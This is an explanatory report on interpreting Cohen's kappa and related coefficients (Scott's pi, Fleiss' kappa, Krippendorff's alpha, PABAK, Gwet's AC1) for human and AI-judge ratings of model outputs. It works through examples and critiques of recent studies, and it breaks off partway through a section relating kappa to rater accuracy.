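# Interpreting Cohen's kappa for subjective ratings of model outputs, and what majority voting does to the labels

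## How kappa is calculated and what it measures

Cohen's kappa measures how much two people agree when they sort the same items into categories. It corrects the share of matching labels for the matches expected if the two people chose their labels independently. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960, and researchers in medicine, psychology and linguistics have since used it to check diagnoses, interview codings and annotated texts.

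In AI work, kappa usually accompanies human ratings of model outputs. Raters mark a chatbot's answer as helpful or unhelpful, call a generated image attractive or ugly, or pick the better of two summaries. Developers use these ratings to compare models, to train them, and to test AI judges, which are language models that rate outputs in place of people. Raters often disagree on such questions, so anyone who relies on the ratings needs to know what a given kappa means.

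### Two raters and 100 answers

Suppose that raters A and B read the same 100 chatbot answers and mark each one as helpful or not.

| | B: helpful | B: not helpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: helpful** | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| **A: not helpful** | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They give the same label to 45 + 25 = 70 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.70. But people with no shared view would also match fairly often. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York guide to kappa, describes a 1990 review in which a panel of doctors judged whether past caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on between 60% and 82.5% of the cases. If two doctors each called 80% of the operations appropriate, with no connection between their choices, they would still agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. Chance agreement also depends on the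 number of labels. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two people who choose labels at random, with each label equally likely, will match half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three.

Chance agreement puts a number on this for the raters at hand. A marks 60% of the answers as helpful, and so does B. If their choices were unrelated, both would say "helpful" on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the answers and both would say "not helpful" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52. Kappa is then:

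kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.18 / 0.48 = 0.375

The numerator is the agreement that the raters reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. Kappa can also be calculated from the disagreements. If A and B had rated independently, each using the labels as often as they did here, they would be expected to disagree on 48 answers. They disagreed on 30, which is 37.5% fewer, so kappa is 0.375.

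A kappa of 1 means that the raters gave the same label to every item. A kappa of 0 means that they agreed as often as expected by chance, given how often each rater used each label. A negative kappa means that they agreed less often than that, but a small negative value doesn't necessarily indicate a serious problem. Artstein and Poesio describe a task in which 95% of the items belong to one category. Two raters who each use that label 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of about −0.05. A likely cause of a large negative value is that one rater reversed the scale.

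### What "chance" means

Chance agreement is how often the labels would match if each rater kept the same overall mix of labels but spread it over the items independently of the other rater. It is a baseline for comparison, and calculating it doesn't require assuming that raters sometimes guess, although the word "chance" misleads many readers into thinking so. A and B may have weighed every answer with care. A model of guessing would need a further quantity that the formula does not include, such as how often each rater does not know what to say.

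Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to improve on earlier ways of measuring agreement between raters. According to Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) in *Beyond kappa*, some researchers reported only the percentage of matches, while others ran a chi-square test on the table of labels. The chi-square test responds to any association between two raters, including consistent disagreement. Cohen wanted a measure that rose only with agreement and discounted the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater used each label.

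Other definitions of chance agreement give different values. An older coefficient called S assumes that every label is equally likely. Scott's pi, from 1955, pools both raters' labels into one mix, while Cohen's kappa keeps the two mixes separate. Artstein and Poesio apply all three to 100 utterances that two people sorted into statements and requests for information, again with an observed agreement of 0.70. One person used "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times. S is 0.40, pi is 0.341 and kappa is 0.348. The gap between pi and kappa grows as the raters' mixes become more different. It is small here and zero in the chatbot example, where A and B have identical mixes. Artstein and Poesio argue that the choice should depend on whether the question calls for a baseline of chance agreement between arbitrary raters, as in pi, or between the particular people who did the work, as in kappa.

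### Ordered scales: weighted kappa

On a scale from 1 to 5, a 4 against a 5 is a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Ordinary kappa counts both simply as a mismatch. In 1968 Cohen published weighted kappa, which gives each mismatch a penalty according to its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two scores divided by the greatest possible distance. On a 1 to 5 scale, the penalty is 1/4 for scores one point apart, 2/4 for two points, 3/4 for three and 1 for four. Quadratic weights square these fractions, so the penalty for scores one point apart drops to 1/16, while the penalty for a 1 against a 5 stays at 1.

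Suppose two raters each score ten answers from 1 to 5, use every score exactly twice, and agree on six answers. The table compares two cases for the other four. In the first, the raters' scores are one point apart (1 and 2, 2 and 1, 3 and 4, 4 and 3). In the second, one rater gives a 1 and the other a 5 on each answer, and each rater gives the 5 twice.

| The four mismatches | Ordinary kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
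|---|---|---|---|
| One step apart | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 1 against 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.60 |

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, while weighted kappa can give partial credit for near misses. That credit can range from 0.50 to 0.90 depending on the weights the researcher chooses, so a weighted kappa published without its weights is nearly impossible to interpret. Banerjee and colleagues specify that researchers set the weights before they collect the data. Weights can also apply to unordered categories when some confusions are worse than others. In *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) work through 200 hypothetical cases in three categories, where kappa rises from 0.429 to 0.508 when some mismatches earn partial credit.

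### More raters, and gaps in the data

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between exactly two raters. Most rating studies use more, and many that report "kappa" are reporting Fleiss' kappa, which Joseph Fleiss proposed in 1971. In Fleiss' kappa, agreement on an item is the share of rater pairs who gave it the same label.

Suppose a third rater, C, joins the chatbot study, and every pair of raters has the same table as A and B. Suppose also that all three raters mark 35 answers as helpful, two mark 30, one marks 15, and none marks the remaining 20. The 55 unanimous answers each score 1 for agreement. The 45 split answers each score 1/3, because only one of the three pairs of raters agrees. The average is 0.70. To calculate chance agreement, Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's labels, squares the share of each label and adds the squares, which again gives 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Fleiss' kappa is therefore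 also 0.375.

The two coincide only because all three raters have the same mix of labels. Since Fleiss pools the labels, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, and Artstein and Poesio trace a good deal of confusion in the literature to the misleading name. Pooling also means the formula can be applied without knowing who gave which label, which suits crowdsourced studies, where different people rate different items. However, every item must have the same number of ratings, as James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these measures. Some researchers instead average Cohen's kappa across all pairs of raters, but Artstein and Poesio consider it better practice to use a coefficient built for several raters.

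Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of the family. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and media. It has the same shape as weighted kappa:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings, and works with categories, ranks or numbers once the researcher has chosen how to measure the distance between two values. It excludes items with only one rating, since there is nothing to compare that rating with. Alpha is therefore the natural choice when raters skip items or the number of ratings per item varies. The choice of distance affects the result. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) uses one set of ratings from four observers on twelve items and obtains 0.743 if the values 1 to 5 are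 treated as names, 0.815 if they are ranks, 0.849 if they are numbers with equal steps, and 0.797 if they are amounts measured from a true zero.

Alpha is not quite equal to Cohen's kappa when two raters assign unordered categories and no ratings are missing, although James states that it is. Alpha pools the two raters' labels, as Scott's pi does, and adds a correction for small samples. For the 100 utterances above, alpha is 0.344 and kappa is 0.348. That difference is trivial, but it grows when the raters' mixes of labels diverge.

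### Numerical scores: the intraclass correlation

When raters give numerical scores, such as 0 to 100 for fluency, researchers usually use the intraclass correlation. It is the share of the total variance in the scores that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or random error. A value of 1 means that all the variance comes from differences between items.

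The intraclass correlation comes in several versions, which can give very different results for the same ratings. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, imagine three judges who rate ten counsellors for empathy on a nine-point scale. The judges rank the counsellors identically but differ in strictness, so their average scores are 3, 5 and 7. The intraclass correlation is 1.00 if the researcher ignores differences in strictness and 0.18 if the researcher counts them as error. Both figures are correct. The higher figure suits a study in which the same judges score everything and only the ranking matters. The lower figure is appropriate when different people rate different items, because an answer's score then depends on how strict its rater was.

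The figure can also describe either one rater's scores or the average over all raters. The average is normally steadier, so its figure can be much higher.

Banerjee and colleagues explain that weighted kappa with quadratic weights can be read as a form of intraclass correlation. These agreement coefficients are closely related, but they do not share a common scale. A weighted kappa of 0.75 in one study and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 in another may describe equally consistent raters. Two studies can be meaningfully compared only if they used the same coefficient with the same weights or distances, and even then the mix of labels can distort the comparison.

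### Agreement, reliability and validity

All these coefficients start from agreement, meaning whether the raters gave the same labels to these items on this occasion. Researchers usually want to know about reliability, which is how far repeating the rating would give the same result, and they have to infer it from agreement. Artstein and Poesio reason that if different people produce similar labels, they have probably understood the instructions in a similar way and will go on applying them consistently.

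For plain categories, agreement and reliability are nearly the same, but scores can have one without the other. Tinsley and Weiss describe a case in which strict and lenient judges never give a counsellor the same score, yet rank all ten identically. In their reverse case, three judges give almost everyone a 4 or a 5. Their scores are close together but barely separate one counsellor from another, so the intraclass correlation is low. This happens easily with chatbot answers if the models are all fairly good.

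People who rate the same items the same way twice do not necessarily agree with each other. Tinsley and Weiss observe that three raters could disagree completely and still each repeat their own earlier ratings perfectly.

A high kappa cannot establish that ratings are valid, meaning that they measure what they are meant to measure. Two raters who both mark the longer answers as helpful and the shorter ones as unhelpful will reach a kappa of 1, but they will have measured length. James adds that agreement can also rise when instructions are oversimplified or when tight deadlines push people towards superficial judgements.

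The implications of a low kappa are more disputed. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition of validity because, they argue, if raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not fit the material. That is reasonable for the linguistic labels they had in mind, but raters judging helpfulness or beauty may also disagree because they want different things, even if they all understood the question.

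### The usual workflow

In most studies that collect ratings of model outputs, researchers write instructions and have several people, often three or five, rate each item. The researchers then compute one coefficient over the whole data set and report it, perhaps with a word such as "fair" or "moderate" from a conventional scale. They keep the majority label for each item, the one that more than half of its raters chose, and use those labels to train or grade a model, often without using the individual ratings again.

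James recommends that researchers also report how the labels were distributed, and suggests that on subjective tasks, preserving disagreement may be better than forcing a single answer. But James cites a survey by Klie and colleagues of 591 language data sets, which found that quality control was inconsistent and that many papers reported agreement without accounting for imbalanced labels or sample size.

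In the three-rater study, this routine would produce a kappa of 0.375 and a file with 65 answers marked helpful and 35 marked unhelpful. The kappa describes the 300 individual ratings, not the reliability of the 100 majority labels in the file, which is usually higher. Someone who receives only the file cannot tell the 35 answers that all three raters found helpful from the 30 that one rater marked unhelpful.

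## Checking a kappa before interpreting it

Raters A and B reached a kappa of 0.375 on the 100 chatbot answers. On the most widely used verbal scale that is "fair" agreement, and many papers give no interpretation beyond that word. On other scales the same figure is "poor" or "minimal". Kappa also depends on how common each label is, how many categories the raters can choose from, how the researcher weights near misses and, in a small sample, luck. A reader has to check all of this before drawing conclusions about the raters.

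### Where "fair" and "moderate" come from

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, called kappas below 0 "poor" and divided the values from 0 to 1 into five equal bands: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" beyond that. They described these divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and gave no evidence that ratings become fit for some purpose at 0.41 or 0.61. They offered the bands as benchmarks for discussing a worked example in consistent terms. In that example, one neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted the same patients into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients (a kappa of 0.21) and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients (0.30).

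Other authors set different cutoffs. Joseph Fleiss, in a 1981 textbook, called values below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.75 fair to good, and higher values excellent. Klaus Krippendorff set stricter limits for alpha, which *Digital physiotherapy assessment vs conventional face-to-face physiotherapy assessment* lists as 0.67 for acceptable data and 0.80 for reliable data. Mary McHugh argued in 2012 that the usual wording is too lenient for health research because it implies that a kappa as low as 0.41 might be acceptable. Her scale labels values from 0.21 "minimal", from 0.40 "weak", from 0.60 "moderate", from 0.80 "strong" and above 0.90 "almost perfect". *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of ultrasound readings, uses McHugh's scale alongside the 1977 bands.

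| Value | Landis and Koch | Fleiss | McHugh | Krippendorff (for alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | fair | poor | minimal | below the limit |
| 0.50 | moderate | fair to good | weak | below the limit |
| 0.62 | substantial | fair to good | moderate | below the limit |
| 0.78 | substantial | excellent | moderate | acceptable |

AI papers draw on several of these scales, often without naming one. *AdversaBench* (2026), a system for finding prompts that make language models fail, describes 0.6 to 0.8 as "moderate", which Landis and Koch called "substantial". In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) call one kappa of 0.57 "moderate", which fits Landis and Koch's scale, and another of 0.77 "excellent", which fits Fleiss's. They also call an average of 0.411 "fair", which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

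*Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that whether agreement is good enough depends on what the ratings are for. No scale can therefore settle the question. James reports a proposal by Wong and colleagues to drop fixed thresholds for subjective tasks and instead compare an agreement figure with the one found when other people repeat the same task.

### Three kappas from 90% agreement

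Suppose A and B now check answers for harmful content. The table shows three possible sets of 100 answers. In each set the raters agree on 90 answers and disagree on 10. Only A labels five of those 10 "harmful", and only B labels the other five "harmful". The sets differ only in how often the raters use that label.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say "acceptable" | 45 | 85 | 90 |
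| Only A says "harmful" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only B says "harmful" | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both say "harmful" | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.905 |
| **Kappa** | **0.80** | **0.44** | **−0.05** |
| Agreement on "harmful" | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The disagreements explain the drop in kappa. If A and B had labelled independently, they would have disagreed on 50 answers in set 1, 18 in set 2 and 9.5 in set 3. They actually disagreed on 10 in each set, which is far fewer than 50, somewhat fewer than 18 and slightly more than 9.5.

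"Agreement on 'harmful'" is the chance that, when one rater marks an answer as harmful, the other does too. In set 2 each rater marked ten answers as harmful and they had five in common, so the figure is 50%. In set 3 each rater marked five and they had none in common, so it is 0%. The same calculation for "acceptable" gives 90%, 94% and 95% for the three sets, so disagreement on the rare label hardly affects the overall percentage.

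The last two rows show the usual substitutes for kappa when one label dominates. The first is the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. With k categories it is:

PABAK = (k × observed agreement − 1) / (k − 1)

With two labels, PABAK is twice the observed agreement minus one, so it equals 0.80 whenever two raters agree on 90% of the items, regardless of how the labels are distributed. The formula is the same as for S, an older coefficient that assumes every label is equally likely. James calls S rarely used and warns that it does not account for imbalanced labels, yet researchers now choose PABAK because their labels are imbalanced. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance from language models in India, reports PABAK but not Cohen's kappa for checks of its translations, and describes the results as "almost perfect" on the 1977 scale. With two labels, any raw agreement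 above 90.5% would put PABAK in that range.

The second substitute is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in 2001. It has the same form as kappa but a different baseline. With two labels:

chance agreement in AC1 = 2 × q × (1 − q)

Here q is the share of both raters' combined ratings that use one of the labels. In set 2, q is 0.1 for "harmful", so the baseline is 0.18 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this baseline can never exceed 0.5. Gwet reasons that raters choose at random only on some items, and that lopsided labels are a sign that there were few such items. As a label becomes rarer, AC1 subtracts less, whereas kappa subtracts more.

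### Is a low kappa a defect or a warning?

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described the combination of high agreement and low kappa as a paradox in 1990, and many AI papers cite them to justify disregarding a low kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of AI judges, omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately skewed, and relies on raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media comments, reports kappas, including some of 0.000. It attributes them to prevalence and concludes from raw agreement and AC1 that reliability was strong.

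In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of moral judgement, a language model rewrote posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly, and two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts. The reviewers agreed 98% of the time on whether each rewrite had changed the intended feature, but kappa was 0.00. One reviewer had said yes to all 100 and the other to 98. When one rater gives every item the same label, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the other rater's share of that label, so kappa is exactly zero. It would also have been zero if the second reviewer had said yes to only 40.

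Kappa is undefined when both raters give every item the same label, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva correctly print a dash for a check that both reviewers passed every time. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although its raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for the first and all 14 for the second. The 0.00 for the second attribute cannot be right, because with full agreement kappa is 1 if the raters used more than one label and undefined if they used only one.

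Kappa is also unstable when one label is rare. The two reviewers of the moral dilemmas passed 99% and 95% of the rewrites for both coherence and overall quality, but kappa was 0.32 for coherence and −0.02 for overall quality. Tables reconstructed from these percentages show that the reviewers failed one rewrite in common on coherence and none on overall quality, so a single rewrite moved agreement from "poor" to "fair". *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which Gwet's AC1, another agreement coefficient, often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet, 2013) cites well-documented statistical problems with kappa and tests both coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorder in 67 patients.

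But AC1 can be high even when raters agree only by chance. Suppose two people each mark a random 95% of answers as acceptable, independently of each other. They will agree on about 90.5% of the answers, which gives a kappa of about 0 and an AC1 of about 0.90. AC1 is high because 2 × q × (1 − q) is the rate at which two such people would be expected to disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. According to *Multi-Label Agreement*, Vach and Gerke argued in 2023 that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and does not repair the original measure. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it inappropriate to apply the 1977 labels to AC1.

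In another check from the moral-judgement study, two reviewers judged whether each of 100 rewrites had introduced unintended changes. One flagged 19 and the other flagged 8. They agreed on 75%, and kappa was −0.04. Of the 26 rewrites that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged only one, and one or two would be expected if they had flagged independently. The low kappa here is an accurate warning that the reviewers did not recognise the same faults, yet AC1 for the same table is 0.67, which is "substantial" on the 1977 scale.

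*AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models locate events in video, had a second annotator check its quality-control decisions. It reports agreement as AC1 and calls the result "substantial to near-perfect". The highest AC1 is 0.947, for sports videos, where the annotators agreed on 95% of decisions. All the published AC1 values are consistent with a sample of 100 decisions per subject area. If that was the sample size, the sports annotators disagreed on five decisions and never rejected the same item, so Cohen's kappa would be zero or slightly below. For surgery videos, which have the lowest AC1 at 0.782, the annotators would have rejected the same four items and disagreed on 17 others, for a kappa of at least 0.22. Kappa would rank sports last of the five areas, although AC1 ranks it first.

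The right coefficient depends on the claim. If the claim is that most of the rewritten posts were sound, the share that both reviewers passed is direct evidence for it, even when kappa is near zero. If the claim is that reviewers can tell a faulty rewrite from a sound one, raw agreement is nearly irrelevant, and PABAK only rescales it. The same distinction applies to *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), in which three experts reviewed a language model's annotations of 25 records of AI research agents at work. The experts agreed on 92.6% of their judgements, with an overall kappa of 0.067. They therefore disagreed on 7.4%, and the kappa implies that about 7.9% disagreement would be expected by chance. These figures are reasonable evidence that annotation errors were uncommon, but almost no evidence that the experts could find them.

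A low kappa in such data does not prove that raters lack the ability either. Five flags per rater, as in set 3, are too few to tell. Researchers can collect more of the rare cases, for example by adding answers that a filter or an earlier reader has marked as suspicious. They should then state that the new kappa applies to the enriched sample.

### Unequal raters, more categories and different weights

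Kappa can rise when raters become less alike in how often they use each label. In the original chatbot study, A and B each marked 60 answers as helpful, and their 30 disagreements split evenly. Now suppose that A is more lenient and B stricter. They still agree that 45 answers are helpful and 25 are not, but A finds the other 30 helpful and B does not. A now marks 75 answers as helpful and B marks 45. Chance agreement falls from 0.52 to 0.475, so kappa rises from 0.375 ("fair") to 0.43 ("moderate"), even though the raters still agree on only 70 answers.

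Scott's pi, which pools the two raters' label mixes, stays at 0.375. Both figures are correct, but the one-sided pattern may have a simple cause, such as different ideas of how good an answer must be to count as helpful. Given how often A and B used each label, they could not have agreed on more than 70 answers, so 0.43 was the highest kappa they could have reached. Readers can see this only in the full table.

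Kappa also depends on the number of categories. If raters agree on 70% of items and use all the categories equally often, kappa is 0.40 with two categories, 0.55 with three and 0.625 with five, because chance agreement falls as the number of categories rises. On the 1977 scale, those values are "fair", "moderate" and "substantial".

Raw agreement usually falls as categories are added, because raters have more distinctions to disagree about. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort a language model's free-form moral advice into five verdicts, such as "narrator at fault" and "everyone at fault". The two agreed on 66.1% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.57. When the researchers merged the verdicts into two groups, according to whether the narrator bore any blame, agreement rose to 88.7% and kappa to 0.76. The merged figure supports claims about whether the narrator was to blame, but not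 about how the blame was shared. The two kappas may also cover different responses, because the appendix gives a sample of 59 and no whole number out of 59 comes to 88.7%.

On ordered scales, the choice of weights can also change how kappa is interpreted. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin et al., 2026), two tax lawyers scored a language model's summaries of legal issues from 1 to 5. Kappa for how well the model judged the breadth of each issue was 0.40 ("fair") with linear weights and 0.48 ("moderate") with quadratic weights. Quadratic weights can also lower kappa, as they did for the completeness of the summaries, from 0.18 to 0.08. This can happen when a few large disagreements outweigh many small ones.

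Weighting does not change kappa when the raters use only two neighbouring scores. For the form of the summaries, the lawyers gave identical scores to 78.6% of 28 items and were never more than a point apart, yet kappa was −0.11 with both sets of weights. If they used only 4s and 5s, the published figures fit a table in which one lawyer gave two 4s, the other gave four 4s, and no summary received a 4 from both. Piccioli and colleagues treat this as the kappa paradox and prefer AC2, the weighted version of AC1. The scores support the view that both lawyers found the form good, but they can't be used to tell which summaries were weaker.

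### How far kappa could move by luck

A kappa from 100 items is an estimate, and another 100 items would give a different value. Medical Algorithms, an online reference for clinical formulas, gives a simple approximation of the uncertainty:

standard error = √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / (number of items × (1 − chance agreement)²)]

The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below kappa to 1.96 above. Suppose two raters agree on 70 of 100 items and chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is 0.40 and the standard error is √(0.21 / 25) = 0.092, so the interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.58. That covers nearly all of both the "fair" and "moderate" ranges. For A and B's original kappa of 0.375, the interval is about 0.19 to 0.56, which reaches from "slight" to "moderate".

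The interval shrinks slowly as the sample grows. With 400 items, the kappa of 0.40 would have an interval of about 0.31 to 0.49, which still crosses the dividing line. Narrowing it to plus or minus 0.05 would take about 1,300 items.

Rare labels widen the interval because they shrink the term (1 − chance agreement). In set 1 above, with 90% agreement and balanced labels, the interval is about 0.68 to 0.92. In set 2, with the same agreement and number of answers, it is about 0.12 to 0.77. For the kappa of 0.32 on coherence in the moral-judgement study, the formula gives −0.33 to 0.97, which is too wide to be informative.

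The approximation treats chance agreement as a known constant, although it is estimated from the same sample. Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt's 1969 formula allows for this. Researchers can also use the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data with replacement and recalculates kappa each time. If several items share a source, such as ten answers to the same prompt, the researcher should resample whole prompts with all their answers, since those answers are likely to resemble each other. Piccioli and colleagues resampled whole court judgments to calculate intervals for their accuracy scores.

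None of these methods accounts for the choice of raters. The interval for A and B shows how much their kappa might change with new answers, but the kappa for a different pair of raters could fall well outside it.

### A test case: 85% agreement and a kappa near 0.5

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 AI judges with human labels on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 verdicts. One benchmark, MT-Bench, contains 2,391 comparisons of two chatbot answers, in which human experts chose the first answer, the second or a tie. The judges' raw agreement with the experts ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, but their kappas ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a raw agreement of 0.848 and a kappa of 0.489.

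Norman and colleagues call the difference "kappa deflation" and stress that it appeared for every judge. It had to. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* includes a short proof that kappa is always lower than raw agreement unless agreement is perfect, provided that chance agreement is above zero. The difference is:

raw agreement − kappa = chance agreement × (1 − raw agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

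The gap between raw agreement and kappa averaged 39 percentage points on MT-Bench. Norman and colleagues attribute its size to the benchmark's three balanced labels, which put chance agreement at about one third. But with that baseline, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.78. Even with two balanced labels, it would be 0.70. For 85% agreement to give a kappa of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 0.71, which requires very lopsided labels. The paper also states that balanced labels raise chance agreement, when they actually keep it low.

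More likely, the two figures cover different items. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that the human experts called a tie. The paper doesn't state which items went into kappa, but it describes the agreement values as computed over the full benchmark and lists "tie" among the labels, which suggests that kappa includes the ties. Suppose that experts call 20 of 100 comparisons a tie and split the other 80 evenly, while a judge picks each side half the time and never calls a tie. If the judge matches the experts on 85% of the 80, it matches them on 68 of the full 100. Chance agreement is 0.40, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 0.47, close to the published values. In that case, most of the apparent drop from raw agreement to kappa comes from including the ties, and the rest from the correction for chance.

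The results on RewardBench support this reading. Judges there choose between a better and a worse answer, shown in random order, with no ties. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the human labels on 94.3% of the pairs. With two equally common labels, that agreement would give a kappa of 0.886, and the published figure is 0.879.

RewardBench also shows how much an arbitrary choice can affect kappa. Its standard setup always puts the better answer first, so the human label is always "A". Norman and colleagues report that kappa is 0.000 for every judge with that order, and that it ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 after they randomised the order. The zeros came from a flaw in the test and contained no information about the judges' skill. When the better answer is always first, a judge that understands the answers looks the same as one that always picks the first.

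The paper presents its figures as exact values for each benchmark, without confidence intervals. That is defensible for describing those 2,391 comparisons, but a reader choosing a judge for new material needs to know the uncertainty. Under the assumptions in the example above, the interval would extend about 0.03 either way, while neighbouring judges in the MT-Bench ranking differ by less than 0.01 on average. Comparing two judges on the same items can be more precise, but readers can't make that comparison from the published figures.

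Ratings can also agree closely and still be biased. When Norman and colleagues ran the judges repeatedly on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B's verdicts were almost identical across runs, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.992. It also had the strongest bias towards one position of the 21 judges, and changed its verdict on 19% of the pairs when the answers swapped places.

### What to ask for beside a kappa

The most useful addition to a reported kappa is the full table of the two raters' labels. From it a reader can calculate every coefficient in this section, see whether one rater is stricter, and check agreement on the rare label. If a paper with two labels gives only the raw agreement and how often each rater used the rare label, a reader can still reconstruct the table. The number of items that both raters gave the rare label is half of what remains after subtracting the number of disagreements from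 the sum of their counts for that label. For the unintended changes in the moral-judgement study, that is (19 + 8 − 25) / 2 = 1.

Raw agreement should be calculated on the same items as kappa, with ties and skipped items treated the same way. The confidence interval should be reported with the number of items and the method used to calculate it. If the scale is ordered, it is essential to report the weights. The exact name of the coefficient is also essential, because "kappa" may mean Cohen's, Fleiss' or the prevalence-adjusted version.

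## What a fair or moderate kappa says about the raters

The kappa of 0.375 between raters A and B doesn't show how well they can tell helpful answers from unhelpful ones unless we assume something about why they disagreed. If every answer has a right label, and A and B were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, then each mislabeled about 18 of the 100 answers. But if helpfulness depends on what the reader wants, perhaps neither made any mistakes.

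Fair or moderate kappa values are normal for subjective tasks. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, put typical agreement coefficients at 0.2 to 0.4 for judging whether online comments are toxic, and at 0.3 to 0.5 for user satisfaction and preferences.

In this report, the error model is the assumption that every item has a right label, which raters sometimes miss. Annotated data sets traditionally rest on this assumption, according to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), although researchers increasingly question it. The opinion model assumes that an item has no single right label, only a share of people who would choose each label. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, make a similar distinction between "global" and "individual" ground truth.

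### The error model: kappa as accuracy

Suppose that half of the answers are truly helpful, that each rater gives the right label with probability a, and that the raters make their mistakes independently. With two labels, the raters agree when both are right, which has probability a², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)². Each rater uses each label half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5. Then:

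kappa = (a² + (1 − a)² − 0.5) / 0.5 = 4a² − 4a + 1 = (2a − 1)²

Turned round, this gives the accuracy that a kappa implies:

a = (1 + √kappa) / 2

The quantity 2a − 1 is 0 for a rater who tosses a coin and 1 for a rater who is always right. Kappa is the square of this quantity because both raters make mistakes. For a rater who is right 80% of the time, the quantity is 0.6, so two such raters have a kappa of only 0.36. Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, gives the same figure and warns that researchers who follow the usual verbal scales could discard a useful procedure because of a kappa this low.

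Squaring also hides whether the raters are mostly right or mostly wrong. Two raters who were each right only 18% of the time, perhaps because they had both reversed the labels, would have the same kappa as two who were each right 82% of the time. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026), which applies the error model to machine learning, excludes this case by assuming that no rater is wrong more than half the time.

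| Kappa | Accuracy, two balanced labels | Accuracy, five balanced labels | Accuracy, two labels, 5% of items positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72% | 56% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 82% | 71% | 94% |
| 0.6 | 89% | 82% | 97% |
| 0.8 | 95% | 92% | 99% |

With two balanced labels, "fair" agreement on the 1977 scale therefore means an accuracy of roughly 73% to 82%, and "moderate" agreement means 82% to 89%. Sampling error in kappa also makes the accuracy estimate uncertain. The 95% interval for A and B's kappa, 0.19 to 0.56, corresponds to accuracies from about 72% to 87%.

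The column for five labels uses a more general formula. If there are k equally common categories and a rater's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones:

kappa = ((k × a − 1) / (k − 1))²

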